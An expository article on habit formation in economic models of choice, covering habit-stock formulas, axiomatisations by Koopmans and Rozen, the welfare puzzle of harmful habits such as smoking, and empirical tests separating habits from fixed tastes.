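# Habit Formation in Choice Models and the Welfare Problem of Harmful Habits

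## What is a habit in a model of choice?

In economics and decision theory, habit formation means that a person's present preferences depend on their own past consumption. Usually, having consumed more in the past makes the person want more now. Economists have included habit formation in models of saving, share prices and addiction. It also complicates welfare economics, the study of whether people are better or worse off, because welfare economists normally judge an outcome by the tastes of the person who lives with it, and when habits form, some choices change those tastes.

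### Preferences, utility and time

In this literature, a preference is a ranking. *Consumer Theory*, by Barten and Böhm, treats it as a relation between pairs of bundles of goods, in which the consumer finds one bundle at least as good as the other. The consumer then picks the most preferred bundle that the budget allows. A utility function assigns higher numbers to higher-ranked bundles.

Economists cannot observe a person's ranking of options directly, so they infer it from choices. Someone who takes tea when coffee costs the same presumably likes tea at least as well. The usual welfare rule goes a step further and treats the option a person chooses as better for that person than the options passed up. Drawing on the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, points out two limits to inferring preferences from choices that apply even without habits.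 Choices reveal nothing about options never on offer, and they reveal a preference only if the chooser perceived the options correctly.

Choices over time call for a ranking of whole streams of consumption. The standard formula is discounted utility, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937:

U = u(c₁) + δu(c₂) + δ²u(c₃) + …

Here c₁ is consumption in the first period, u is the value of one period's consumption, and the discount factor δ, normally a little below 1, reduces the weight on later periods. With δ = 0.9, next year's utility counts for nine-tenths as much as this year's. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) quote Samuelson as writing that "any connection between utility as discussed here and any welfare concept is disavowed". Economists soon adopted the formula anyway, both to predict behaviour and to judge public policy.

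The formula assumes time separability, meaning that the value of consumption in one period does not depend on consumption in other periods. In an example from Frederick and colleagues, a person's preference between Italian and Thai food tonight should not depend on whether they ate Italian last night. Hardly anyone has defended this assumption as realistic, and it survived because it is simple. Samuelson himself remarked that yesterday's wine could be expected to affect today's trade-off between wine and milk, and Tjalling Koopmans, who derived the formula from axioms in 1960, conceded much the same.

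### The habit stock

Habit models keep the discounted sum and change what goes inside u. The value of a period becomes u(c, h), where h is the habit stock, a number that sums up past consumption. The condition that makes it a habit is that an extra unit of consumption is worth more when the stock is higher (in calculus, ∂²u/∂c∂h > 0). A common rule for the stock, which Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, take from earlier work by Luc Wathieu, is

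hₜ₊₁ = αcₜ + (1 − α)hₜ

Next period's habit stock is a weighted average of this period's consumption, with weight α, and this period's stock, with weight 1 − α. The parameter α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how fast the stock adjusts. When α = 1, the stock equals last period's consumption, and when α = 0, it never changes. For values in between, consumption k periods ago has weight α(1 − α)ᵏ⁻¹ in the current stock, so its influence shrinks as k grows but never reaches zero.

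Most of the literature uses one of two forms of u. In the additive form, u(c − h), utility depends on the gap between consumption and the stock. In the ratio form, u(c/h), it depends on consumption as a multiple of the stock.

To illustrate the additive form, suppose u is the square root, α is one half, and restaurant spending is measured in hundreds of dollars a year. A person moves to a new city with a habit stock of zero. If they spend 2 in the first year, the stock at the start of the second year is 1. If they spend 12, it is 6. Spending 10 in the second year then yields utility of √(10 − 1) = 3 if first-year spending was 2, but only √(10 − 6) = 2 if it was 12. Raising second-year spending from 10 to 11 adds 0.16 to utility in the first case and 0.24 in the second. Higher past spending therefore lowers the utility of a given amount of current spending but increases the gain from spending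 more.

A stock of past listening might raise both the enjoyment of classical music and the appetite for it, but these effects are separable, and only the second belongs to the definition of a habit. Crawford (2009), in *Habits Revealed*, notes that today's consumption of a harmfully addictive good lowers next period's utility, but that the general model requires only some effect, of either sign. The sign matters for planning. Frederick and colleagues point out that habit formation can favour a falling path of consumption, or one that goes up and down, as well as the rising path people often associate with it, depending on the initial stock and on whether present consumption raises or lowers later utility.

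The choice between the additive and the ratio form affects whether a consumer in the model can quit. Angoshtari, Yu and Yuan (2024), in *Optimal consumption under loss-averse multiplicative habit-formation*, explain that modellers using the additive form usually assume that the marginal value of consumption becomes infinite as consumption falls to the habit stock, which forces consumption to stay at or above the stock forever. Under the averaging rule above, the stock can then never fall, since an average of h and something at least as large as h is at least h, so the consumer cannot quit. The ratio form lets consumption drop below the stock, which makes quitting possible.

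But in the ratio form, a larger stock does not always make extra consumption more valuable. Take the power function u(x) = x¹⁻ᵞ/(1 − γ), where a higher γ means that the value of extra consumption falls faster. In the ratio form, an extra unit is then worth c⁻ᵞhᵞ⁻¹, which rises with the stock only if γ is above 1. Angoshtari and colleagues find γ in this range in earlier studies of the ratio form. The square root has γ = ½, so using it in the ratio form would describe someone who wants more consumption less strongly after consuming more in the past. When γ = 1, the function becomes log c − log h, and the stock lowers utility without changing the value of an extra unit.

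### Satiation, learning and other people

Satiation also makes present consumption less enjoyable after past consumption. A heavy lunch spoils dinner. The difference lies in the desire for more, which satiation lowers. Baucells and Sarin model a sated person as someone who starts the period part of the way up the utility curve: with a satiation level y left over from before, consuming x yields v(y + x) − v(y). They compare the models for a person who consumed one unit in the first period, with half of it carrying over as habit or as satiation. If v is the square root, the second period looks like this:

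| Effect of the past | Utility of one unit | Added utility of a second unit |
|---|---|---|
| None (discounted utility) | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Habit | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Satiation | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Habit formation and satiation both reduce the value of the first unit, but they change the value of the second in opposite directions. Consuming nothing leaves the person below the neutral point in the habit model and at the neutral point in the satiation model. The same good can produce both effects. Baucells and Sarin expect satiation to wear off over short intervals and habits to build over long ones, so that eating sushi yesterday makes a person want it less today, while eating it for years raises the standard against which the person judges it.

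Learning can look like a habit to an observer. A person who tries an unfamiliar dish, likes it and then orders it every week is consuming more because of past consumption, but that experience provided information and need not have changed their tastes. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, formalizes this distinction by dividing what a decision maker carries over from the past into a belief part, which affects predictions and the evaluation of risk, and a taste part, which affects current utility and time preference. One can also test for learning by asking whether the diner would have ordered the dish every week from the start had they known exactly how it would taste. If so, the change was learning, because a habit would have required eating the dish first. The distinction can be unclear in practice, and Jacobs suggests that people with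 limited attention may be unable to tell which has happened to them.

The stock h can also be built from the consumption of a reference group, such as neighbours or the whole economy. Economists call this an external habit, and models that use it are known as "keeping up with the Joneses" models. The working paper *Habit Formation and Keeping Up with the Joneses* uses US credit-card accounts to estimate both external habits and internal ones, which come from a household's own past consumption. It puts the weight of the household's own past consumption at 0.503 and that of its reference group at 0.290. The difference matters for welfare because an external habit is a burden people place on one another, which economists know how to discuss as a spillover, while a person with an internal habit raises the standard that they themselves must later meet. From here on, "habit formation" refers only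 to internal habits.

### Does the consumer see it coming?

A myopic consumer chooses with today's tastes and ignores the effect on tomorrow's. A foresighted consumer (the literature often says "rational") takes that effect into account. The two can value the same consumption very differently. In the additive form with α = ½, one extra unit today raises next year's stock by a half, the following year's by a quarter, and so on, and each rise reduces utility as much as an equal cut in consumption would. If δ = 0.9 and the difference between consumption and the stock stays the same from year to year, the discounted losses add up to about 82 per cent of today's gain. The foresighted consumer therefore values the extra unit at about 18 per cent of what the myopic consumer does. With no discounting, the losses would cancel the gain.

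Day, in *On Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing*, models a myopic consumer who splits an income between two goods. The share spent on the first good next year is proportional to the amount of it consumed this year. If each unit consumed this year adds 12 percentage points to next year's share, the price is 1 and income is 10, consumption of the first good grows by a fifth every year, and a person who starts with a single unit is spending everything on it after thirteen years. With an income of 8, the same person's consumption of the good falls by 4 per cent a year towards zero. Day observes that the consumer believes each change is an improvement, and that it is one by the consumer's tastes at the time.

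Researchers still disagree about which of the two better describes real people.

### Where the models came from

Economists first turned to habits to explain aggregate data. According to Day, they began to concentrate on the idea in 1949, when James Duesenberry and Franco Modigliani tried to explain patterns in national consumption, and T. M. Brown followed in 1952 with evidence from Canada. Hendrik Houthakker and Lester Taylor then applied the idea to individual goods in their 1966 projections of US consumer demand. Jacobs reports that they found habit effects for most of the commodities they considered, but that for some, heavy recent buying was followed by less buying.

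They gave each good a single stock and estimated the sign of its effect from the data. They classed a good as habit-forming if the effect was positive, and took a negative effect to mean that people were adjusting their holdings, as someone does after buying a refrigerator. *On the Dynamics of Dynamic Demand Models* criticises this as a classification after the fact, because the model gives no way to predict which kind a good will be.

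Theorists meanwhile asked whether the purchases a person eventually settles into still maximise anything if tastes keep shifting. W. M. Gorman showed in 1967 that they maximise a single fixed utility function only under stringent conditions, and Robert Pollak later worked out, in *Habit formation and long-run utility functions*, when such a function exists for linear habits. Pollak's earlier paper, *Habit Formation and Dynamic Demand Functions* (1970), had set the pattern for the myopic model. Its fundamental assumption was that people do not take account of how their purchases affect their future preferences.

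In 1973, Harl Ryder and Geoffrey Heal instead assumed foresight, putting the habit stock into a model of optimal economic growth. Growth can be optimal in such a model only if someone, at least a social planner, foresees the change in tastes. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy continued this approach in their 1988 theory of addiction, which relies on adjacent complementarity, the property that more consumption now raises desired consumption in nearby periods. Axioms came later, with Kareen Rozen's work in the 2000s.

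### The first cigarette

A woman who has never smoked accepts a cigarette at a party. Her habit stock is zero, and she would rather smoke no cigarettes that evening than ten. Some years later her stock is high, and she would rather smoke ten than none. Her ranking of the same options has reversed. The usual welfare rule works well enough for either evening, because it judges each by her ranking at the time: smoking none was better for her then, and smoking ten is better for her now. It is much harder to apply the rule to the cigarettes that changed her ranking.

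If she foresaw all of it at the party, we can still apply the rule, because her choice already weighed the later years. If she was myopic, she never made a choice that compared the two lives, and her daily purchases don't provide that comparison either. In the restaurant example, the modest past gave a utility of 3 and the lavish past a utility of 2. If we add one-fifth of the habit stock to the formula, making it √(c − h) + h/5, both pasts give 3.2. A myopic person would buy the same things under either formula, because the stock is already fixed on any given day and the added term is the same whatever the person buys.

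So two economists could agree on how much this woman will smoke and when, and still disagree about whether the habit has harmed her. To say that her first cigarette made her worse off, they would need evidence beyond her daily purchases, or a reason to give one of her two rankings priority over the other.

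## Which choices would show that a person's tastes have the habit form?

An observer cannot tell from a myopic person's daily purchases which of the two formulas describes their utility, but can learn more from a foresighted person's choices between whole plans. Suppose the restaurant example has the same square-root utility, δ = 0.9 and a habit stock equal to half of last year's spending. A foresighted person who has never eaten out can spend either 6 or 9 this year, and will spend 5 in every later year. Spending 6 yields √6 this year and √(5 − 3) next year, for a discounted total of 3.72. Spending 9 yields 3.64. The plans have the same value from the third year on, so the person prefers 6. The rival formula adds one-fifth of the stock to each year's utility, which raises the totals to 4.26 and 4.45, so under that formula the person prefers 9.

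An axiomatisation makes this kind of test general by proving that a certain formula represents a person's choices if and only if those choices satisfy certain conditions, called axioms. Researchers can't observe a habit stock directly, so they test the axioms by offering a person two plans and recording which one the person chooses. If the choices violate an axiom, no utility function, discount factor or set of habit weights will make the formula fit.

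### What habits break in Koopmans's axioms

Koopmans's axioms for discounted utility concern a ranking of infinite consumption streams. Technicalities aside, the ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, and consumption must make some difference to it. It must also satisfy independence and stationarity. Independence requires that if two streams have the same consumption in some periods, which stream is better does not depend on what that consumption is. This allows utility to be a sum with one term per period. Stationarity requires that if two streams start with the same consumption, removing that first period and moving the rest one period earlier does not change their ranking. This makes every term the same function u, discounted by one more power of δ each period.

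Habits break independence. Suppose the person in the restaurant example spent 10 last year instead of nothing, so that the stock is now 5. The plan that starts with 6 is then worth 2.27 and the plan that starts with 9 is worth 2.64. With last year's spending written as the first entry, the rankings are:

- (0, 6, 5, 5, …) is better than (0, 9, 5, 5, …)
- (10, 6, 5, 5, …) is worse than (10, 9, 5, 5, …)

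The two streams in each line have the same first entry. Changing that entry from 0 to 10 in both streams reverses the ranking, which independence rules out. Stationarity also fails, because dropping the 10 removes the habit it created.

The person is still consistent over time, which economists call dynamic consistency. If they planned a year ago to spend 10 and then 9, they will want to spend 9 when the time comes. This consistency can hold even when choices look odd by Koopmans's standards. For example, many people prefer a smaller reward today to a larger one tomorrow, but reverse that preference when both rewards are delayed by a month. Luc Wathieu's *Habits and the Anomalies in Intertemporal Choice* (1997) explains this pattern through habits, in a model where the person foresees those habits correctly and carries out every plan.

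The restaurant example also rules out the simplest version of "more is better". The plan that starts with 9 provides more in one year and no less in any other, yet a person with no restaurant habit turns it down.

### Weaning by compensation

Rozen (2010), in *Foundations of Intrinsic Habit Formation*, replaced these axioms with ones that habits can satisfy ("intrinsic" is another word for internal). In Rozen's framework, a person has a separate ranking of streams for each history h of past consumption. The axioms hold if and only if the rankings come from

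U_h(c) = Σ δᵗ u(cₜ − λ₁cₜ₋₁ − λ₂cₜ₋₂ − …)

where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and consumption before year 0 is read from h. Every weight λ is positive, and together they sum to at most 1. Rozen (2008), in a working-paper version of *Foundations of Intrinsic Habit Formation*, describes the weights as decaying geometrically. The restaurant example puts a weight of 0.5 on last year and none on earlier years, so it falls just outside the theorem, but it makes the arithmetic easy.

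Rozen's main idea is to wean a person from a habit by compensating them for it. Suppose someone spent 10 last year, and we want them to choose as if they had spent nothing. Their stock is 5 higher than it would have been, so they need an extra 5 this year. That extra 5 raises next year's stock by 2.5, so they need an extra 2.5 then, 1.25 the year after, and so on. Adding these amounts to the two restaurant plans gives (11, 7.5, 6.25, …) and (14, 7.5, 6.25, …). The person who spent 10 now prefers the plan with the lower start, just as the person with no past preferred 6 to 9, because under each plan both people spend the same amount above their habit in every year.

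The compensation also reveals the weights on past consumption. An extra 10 consumed last year requires compensation of 5 in the first period, so λ₁ is 0.5. Varying consumption two years ago instead would give λ₂, and Rozen shows how to recover the whole sequence of weights from choices.

This works only if the compensating stream is unique, as Rozen requires. Suppose that u(x) = −e⁻ˣ, where x is consumption minus the habit. Adding the same amount to x in every year then multiplies total utility by a positive constant, which leaves every ranking unchanged. The stream 6, 4, 3, 2.5, … would compensate the person just as well as 5, 2.5, 1.25, …, so the first payment would no longer measure the habit.

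Rozen has two further conditions, compensated separability and gains monotonicity. Compensated separability requires Koopmans's kind of independence to hold for consumption minus the habit, although it fails for consumption itself. For example, if two streams both start with 0, and we raise that to 10 in both and add 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on to their later years to offset the stronger habit, their ranking should stay the same.

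Rozen's proof uses this by translating every consumption stream into a stream of consumption minus habit and deriving discounted utility for the translated streams. Consumption cannot be negative, so not every such stream is attainable from every history. For example, a person can consume 3 less than their habit today if they have a habit stock of 4, but not if they have no past consumption. In the *Supplement to "Foundations of Intrinsic Habit Formation"* (2010), Rozen shows that for any finite list of levels above or below the habit, followed by zeros, some history is large enough to make that stream attainable.

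Gains monotonicity replaces "more is better" with the requirement that adding the same amount to consumption in every year from now on is an improvement. An extra unit every year raises consumption relative to the habit by 1 in the first year, by 1 − λ₁ in the second, by 1 − λ₁ − λ₂ in the third, and so on. If the weights λ are positive and sum to at most 1, none of these gains is negative.

The axiom restricts preferences less when people consume less than their habit. When the weights sum to less than 1, Rozen finds that u must rise strictly at positive values of consumption minus habit but may be flat at negative ones, because nobody can stay a fixed amount below their habit forever. If habit is half of last year's spending, someone who spent 10 last year and always spends 1 less than their habit would spend 4, then 1, then −0.5, which is impossible. Rozen's axioms therefore allow a person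 for whom a large shortfall is no worse than a small one. This is a gap for a theory of harmful habits, since people who are trying to quit are usually below their habit.

### When the weights sum to 1

The averaging rule for the stock gives weights that sum to 1. If α is one half, they are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. An extra 10 last year raises the stock by 5, so the person needs an extra 5 this year to compensate. This year's consumption and stock are then both 5 higher, and so is next year's stock, which is their average. Because the compensation keeps the stock 5 higher, the person needs an extra 5 every year after that.

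The table compares this case with the one-year habit and with a habit whose weights are four-fifths as large.

| Weights on past years | Compensation for an extra 10 last year | Rise above the habit from spending 1 more every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on last year only | 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.63, … | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, … |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, … (sum 0.8) | 4, 3.6, 3.24, 2.92, … | 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, … (towards 0.2) |
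| 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, … (sum 1) | 5, 5, 5, 5, … | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13, … (towards 0) |

Rozen therefore distinguishes habits that respond to weaning from habits that persist. In the middle row, the compensation falls by a tenth each year, so it halves in about seven years, while in the bottom row it never falls. A person with a persistent habit can still lose it by consuming less than the stock, which then shrinks. But they have to put up with the shortfall, because no programme of compensation will taper off.

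When the weights sum to 1, the level of steady consumption also makes no difference in the long run, because someone who has always spent 2 and someone who has always spent 200 are both exactly at their habit. A permanent rise in spending is still an improvement, but the benefit wears off.

If the weights could sum to more than 1, gains monotonicity could fail. With a weight of 1.2 on last year alone, an extra unit every year would raise consumption relative to the habit by 1 in the first year and lower it by 0.2 in every later year. If u is a straight line and δ = 0.9, the discounted later losses add up to 1.8 times the first-year gain, so the person would be worse off.

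### Other axioms for foresighted people

In Rozen's formula, the habit is a weighted sum of past consumption. *On the Axiomatization of the Satiation and Habit Formation Utility Models* (He, Dyer and Butler, 2013) allows much more general habits and covers satiation in the same model. Its condition, shifted difference independence, concerns the strength of preferences. If the habit is half of last year's consumption, going from 2 to 3 after consuming nothing last year is as large an improvement as going from 2.5 to 3.5 after consuming 1. The shift of 0.5 is the habit. In the general model, the habit can be a curved function of past consumption, and further conditions make it linear. A single choice shows which of two things a person prefers but not by how much, so this approach needs richer evidence than Rozen's.

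Gerelt Tserenjigmid has also given axioms for linear habits. *Dynamic theory of preferences* (Rustichini and Siconolfi, 2014) is more general and derives a recursive formula, which values a consumption stream by combining current consumption with the value of everything after it. That later value depends on current consumption when the person has habits, but not in Koopmans's version. The formula contains both as special cases, but a recursive formula alone does not determine how past consumption adds up.

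For problems with risk and a finite number of periods, Haskell uses a person's preferences to derive what must be remembered about the past. Two pasts count as the same memory if the person's outside circumstances are the same, if every future plan is equally good after either, and if both conditions still hold whatever the person consumes next. Under the averaging rule with α at one half, someone who consumed 8 and then 2 has the same stock, 3, as someone who consumed 2 and then 5 (taking earlier consumption as zero), so the two pasts count as one memory. Haskell proves that no coarser summary of the past would support a recursive formula. The habit stock derived this way generally consists of several numbers if the weights on past years do not shrink by a constant factor.

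The people in all these models are foresighted.

A person's attitude to risk can also reveal a habit. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a person with no past spending spends 8 or 4 this year, and next year they either repeat that amount or switch to the other. With the one-year habit from the restaurant example, repeating gives an average second-year utility of 1.71, and switching gives 1.22. The person prefers repeating because after a year of high spending they want another. Someone with time-separable utility would have no preference between repeating and switching.

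Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, studies the opposite attitude, a dislike of risks that persist, and connects it to the fear that one's model of the risks is wrong. People with this attitude can also form habits. Lichtendahl, Chao and Bodily (2012), in *Habit Formation from Correlation Aversion*, construct two models of such people and find that their best plan for consuming and investing over an uncertain lifetime follows a habit. So a spending path that follows a habit does not show which attitude to risk the person has, and one would have to offer them gambles like the coin toss to find out.

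### Axioms for momentary desire

In *History-dependent Preferences*, Dolgopolov, Karos and Lehrer (2026) leave out foresight. The person in their framework ranks pairs of an option and a history, such as coffee after a week of tea or tea after a week of coffee. The ranking describes only what the person wants at that moment.

Three independence axioms require the appeal of coffee to stay the same if the whole history of choices is repeated, if its order changes, or if some of the tea in it is replaced by juice. Dolgopolov and colleagues prove that these axioms hold exactly when the appeal of coffee depends only on coffee's share of past choices. A further axiom, familiarity, makes the appeal rise with that share, as in a habit, while the opposite axiom, taste for variety, makes it fall. Their main theorem is about taste for variety and gives conditions under which an option's value is (1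 − its past share) × its intrinsic utility.

For habits such as smoking, the share of past choices leaves out too much because it ignores their order and number. If desire depended only on this share, someone who smoked for ten years and then abstained for ten would want a cigarette exactly as much as someone who abstained for ten years and then smoked for ten. Smoking one cigarette in two opportunities would also have the same effect as smoking a thousand in two thousand.

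Dolgopolov and colleagues conclude that if only the last K choices matter, the axioms imply that history has no effect at all. Take any history that includes both coffee and tea. Repeat it K times and move all the coffee to the end, so that the last K choices are all coffee. Then move all the tea to the end instead. Under the axioms, neither repeating nor reordering a history changes the appeal of any option, so a past of nothing but coffee must have the same effect as a past of nothing but tea. A theory in which recent consumption matters more, such as Rozen's, has to give up the axiom about order.

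### A person has only one past

All of these axioms link choices made after different histories, but each person lives through only one history. Someone who spent 10 last year cannot also show how they would have chosen after spending nothing, so Rozen's condition on compensation may seem impossible to test.

If the person is foresighted, one could have avoided this problem by offering them all four of the restaurant streams listed earlier at the start of last year, since the streams include last year's spending. Their ranking of the two streams that begin with 0 shows how they would choose after spending nothing, and their ranking of the two that begin with 10 shows how they would choose after spending 10. One can test compensation in the same way, by adding 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on to the years after the 10.

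A person's plans show how they would choose after a different history only if the person is dynamically consistent, which means that they foresee how their tastes will change and later want what they planned. The plans of a myopic person, like the consumers in Pollak's early model, reflect only their current tastes. To learn how a myopic person would choose after a different history, researchers have to wait until that person's history changes or study someone else who already has that history. But a later choice may also reflect age or new information, and another person may have had different tastes from the start.

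People may have the same tastes even when their different pasts lead them to choose differently. *Habits as Adaptations*, a laboratory study, varied what participants knew but kept the correlation between the best actions in successive rounds fixed. Past actions affected behaviour only in the version where following them was useful. The study therefore advises caution about modelling habits as a fixed utility over sequences of actions.

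The objection is hardest to answer for momentary desire. A person can choose between coffee and tea after the same past, but can't choose between coffee after one past and tea after another. Suppose coffee and tea are the only drinks, and someone switches to tea after months of coffee. They may have grown tired of coffee, or tea may have become more attractive because they rarely drink it. Their choices would be the same in both cases. Haskell's framework also starts from comparisons between histories, such as the same plan after a traumatic past and after an elating one. Haskell observes that without these comparisons, the rankings that follow different pasts would be hard to connect. Since nobody can choose between two pasts, the comparisons are judgements that a person might report.

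Rozen needs less than this, because the compensation condition only requires one ranking of plans to match another. "Being in the same position" can therefore only mean ranking plans the same way. Compensation makes the person who spent 10 choose like someone who spent nothing, but this does not show that the two are equally well off.

For a foresighted person with the one-year habit, the formula with one-fifth of the stock added ranks plans after every history exactly as Rozen's formula would with u(x) = √x + (9/55)x, because spending more above the habit now also creates larger stocks later. But the two formulas differ on how much the past harms the person. Suppose the plan is to spend 9 this year and 5 in every later year. In the formula with the added stock, this year is worth √4 + 1 = 3 after a past of 10 and √9 = 3 after a past of nothing, so the past has done no damage. In Rozen's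 formula, this year is worth 2.65 after the past of 10 and 4.47 after the past of nothing.

If the person was already choosing with foresight when they spent the 10, both formulas give the same result for that decision. The formulas give different results for habits that formed before the person could plan for them, for instance in childhood, and no later choice between plans can show which formula is right.

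## Can habits be told apart from fixed tastes in real behaviour?

People who smoked yesterday are far more likely to smoke today than people who did not. Smoking may have changed them, or they may have liked it all along. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, uses the term true state dependence for cases where past behaviour itself affects later behaviour, so that an otherwise identical person without that past would now behave differently. Under the alternative, heterogeneity, people differ in lasting ways the researcher has not measured, and their past behaviour only reveals those differences. Habit formation is one form of state dependence. Another is work experience that raises a person's wage, which makes later work more likely without any change in taste.

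### Persistence without a habit

Imagine 1,000 adults who never form habits. Half of them like smoking and have a 90 per cent chance of smoking on any given day. The other half don't like it and have a 10 per cent chance. Neither chance depends on what they did the day before. On an average day 500 people smoke, of whom 450 like smoking and 50 don't. The next day 405 of the 450 and 5 of the 50 smoke again, which is 82 per cent of the first day's smokers. Of the 500 people who did not smoke on the first day, 90 (18 per cent) smoke on the second.

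A second population could consist of 1,000 identical adults who do form habits. Each smokes with a probability of 82 per cent after a day of smoking and 18 per cent after a day without. A researcher who observed either this population or the one with fixed tastes for two days would record the same figures. But if the government banned smoking for one day, 18 per cent of the people with habits would smoke the day after, compared with the usual half of those with fixed tastes.

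A third day of data separates these two populations. Among people who smoked on exactly one of the first two days, fixed tastes imply that half smoke on the third day, regardless of which day they smoked before. With habits, 82 per cent of those who smoked only on the second day smoke on the third, compared with 18 per cent of those who smoked only on the first.

Researchers who have a long record for each person can also compare people only with themselves. Regressing today's smoking on yesterday's across the whole fixed-taste population gives a coefficient of 0.64, the difference between 82 and 18 per cent, even though nobody has a habit. The coefficient falls to zero if each person has their own intercept, which absorbs their average rate of smoking. Heckman applied a more flexible model to the employment of married women. He found that past work made present work more likely for women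 past their childbearing years, even after allowing for heterogeneity, but that the effect was weak for younger women. Methods that handled heterogeneity badly greatly overstated the effect.

### Tastes that drift

Personal intercepts remove only differences between people that stay fixed. A person's taste for cigarettes may drift for reasons unrelated to past smoking, such as a stressful month at work. Recent smoking then predicts present smoking better than distant smoking does, as it would with a habit.

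Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, worked out what drifting tastes can and cannot explain. In their model, people always choose what they like best at the time. The researcher does not observe their tastes, which may persist or change in any way as long as consumption does not affect them. Past choices still help predict later ones because they reveal something about tastes.

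The model has testable limits, however. Suppose one group of shoppers chooses between brands x and y, and a second group with the same mix of tastes can also buy brand z. If z takes customers only from y, the same kinds of people buy x in both groups, so x's buyers should later make the same choices in both. If their choices differ, that would mean having z available had changed people, which cannot happen if tastes merely drift.

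This comparison would not detect a habit, because x's buyers in both groups have consumed the same thing. Lotteries are more useful for that. Frick and colleagues consider parents who apply to an oversubscribed school that allocates places by lottery. Winning and losing parents made the same application, so on average they had the same tastes when they applied. The same reasoning applies to people who enter a draw for a month of free cigarettes. If the winners smoke more than the losers a year later, when everyone pays the normal price, the free month must have had an effect, because drifting tastes cannot explain the difference.

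Without a lottery, evidence against fixed tastes is not by itself evidence of a habit. *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior* (Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues, 2023) models people as drawing a new utility function each period, and found that this model could explain the behaviour of a population that the standard model of fixed tastes could not.

### Testing one household at a time

Crawford avoids the problem of heterogeneity by testing each household's purchases separately, so tastes can differ between households in any way. Each household's tastes must stay fixed, apart from the effect of past consumption. The test covers 2,388 Spanish households that bought tobacco, each observed for up to eight consecutive quarters between 1985 and 1997. It uses their purchases in 14 categories, published prices for those categories and the average interest rate on consumer loans.

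Start with a household that has no habits, plans ahead and can borrow and save freely. It buys each good up to the point where one more unit is worth exactly its price. If extra units are worth less the more it consumes, then prices and quantities must on the whole move in opposite directions. For any two quarters, one can multiply each good's price change by its quantity change and add up the results, and the total must not be positive. (Prices here include an adjustment for interest and impatience, and similar conditions apply to longer sequences of quarters.)

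Suppose a household buys 10 packs of tobacco at a price of 5 in spring and 12 packs at a price of 6 in summer, and nothing else changes. The price change times the quantity change is 1 × 2 = 2, which is positive, so no utility function without habits can explain the purchases.

With a habit, the price of a pack equals its value when smoked plus its effect on the next quarter, which is negative for a harmful good. Crawford calls these two unobserved values shadow prices. Suppose each of the household's 5 winter packs did harm worth 0.5 in spring, each spring pack does harm worth 1 in summer, and each summer pack will do the same in autumn. To cover both the price and the later harm, a pack must be worth 5 + 1 = 6 when smoked in spring and 6 + 1 = 7 when smoked in summer. Present smoking still contributes 1 × 2 = 2 to the total, but past smoking now contributes too. The previous quarter's smoking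 was 5 packs higher in summer than in spring, and the value of each past pack fell from −0.5 to −1, which adds −0.5 × 5 = −2.5. The total is −0.5, so a utility function with a habit can explain why the household bought more at a higher price.

The researcher must check whether any set of shadow prices satisfies all the conditions. The conditions are linear in the shadow prices once the discount factor is fixed, because the quantities are known. Linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear constraints, can then find a solution or show that none exists. Crawford repeats this for discount factors from 0.95 to 1 in steps of 0.005.

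The more freedom a model has, the more easily any behaviour will pass. To allow for this, Crawford also tested randomly generated purchases:

| Model | Households that pass | Random purchases that pass | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No habits | 4.6% | 3.1% | 1.5 |
| Tobacco habit, one quarter of memory | 24.4% | 24.6% | −0.2 |
| Tobacco habit, two quarters of memory | 91.3% | 79.8% | 11.5 |
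| Habits in all goods, one quarter of memory | 98.5% | 90.9% | 7.6 |

Adding a one-quarter tobacco habit raises the pass rate fivefold, but random purchases pass just as often. The evidence for habits therefore comes from the last two rows, where real households pass modestly more often than random ones. Among households that pass with one quarter of memory, the effect of last quarter's smoking is typically about as large as the value of smoking now, but this estimate is unreliable because the one-quarter model does no better than chance.

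Failing the test does not rule out a habit either. The model assumes foresight, so a myopic smoker with a strong habit could easily fail. Some households also faced prices or interest rates that differed from the published prices and average rate used in the test. Crawford finds that for half of the households that failed with a one-quarter habit, changing the interest rate by half a percentage point would be enough to make their behaviour fit the model.

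### A habit that wears out like a refrigerator

It is odd to model smoking as a habit with a memory of only one or two quarters. Demuynck and Verriest (2012), in *I'll never forget my first cigarette*, instead treat the habit as a durable good. A fixed share, d, of the habit stock wears out each quarter, and that quarter's smoking adds to what remains. Crawford's one-quarter model is the case d = 1. The test is still a linear programme once the researcher has fixed d, the discount factor and the initial stock. The survey did not record how much people had smoked before they joined it, so Demuynck and Verriest estimate the initial stock by assuming that it was initially growing at the same rate as consumption.

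They use the same Spanish survey but keep only the 671 households that bought tobacco in all eight quarters. They also test versions of each model in which households may be unable to borrow as much as they want. The figures in brackets are the pass rates for random purchases.

| Model | Free borrowing | Limited borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| No habits | 0.1% (0.1%) | 5.1% (4.0%) |
| One quarter of memory | 25.9% (22.6%) | 74.2% (70.5%) |
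| Habit as a durable good | 52.6% (37.6%) | 86.9% (78.9%) |
| Two quarters of memory | 94.0% (95.7%) | 99.7% (99.5%) |

The durable-habit model shows the largest gap between real and random purchases, with real purchases passing 15 percentage points more often when borrowing is free. Limits on borrowing seem to improve the one-quarter model's results, but random purchases then pass almost as easily as real ones. The two-quarter model did best in Crawford's sample but does slightly worse than chance here, so the evidence on how long the habit lasts is fragile.

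These tests assign the habit to a whole good, although a person may be used to something in it, such as sugar. *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?* (Auer, 2026) extended Crawford's test to product characteristics and applied it to the breakfast cereal purchases of 2,282 US households. When the model treats each cereal as a separate good, adding habits raises the pass rate from 92.6 to 99.6 per cent. When the model assumes that households value cereals only for their characteristics, adding habits for sugar and sodium raises the rate from 52.4 to 54.7 per cent. Most of the failures in that version arise because cereal prices do not match the measured ingredients, a problem unrelated to habits.

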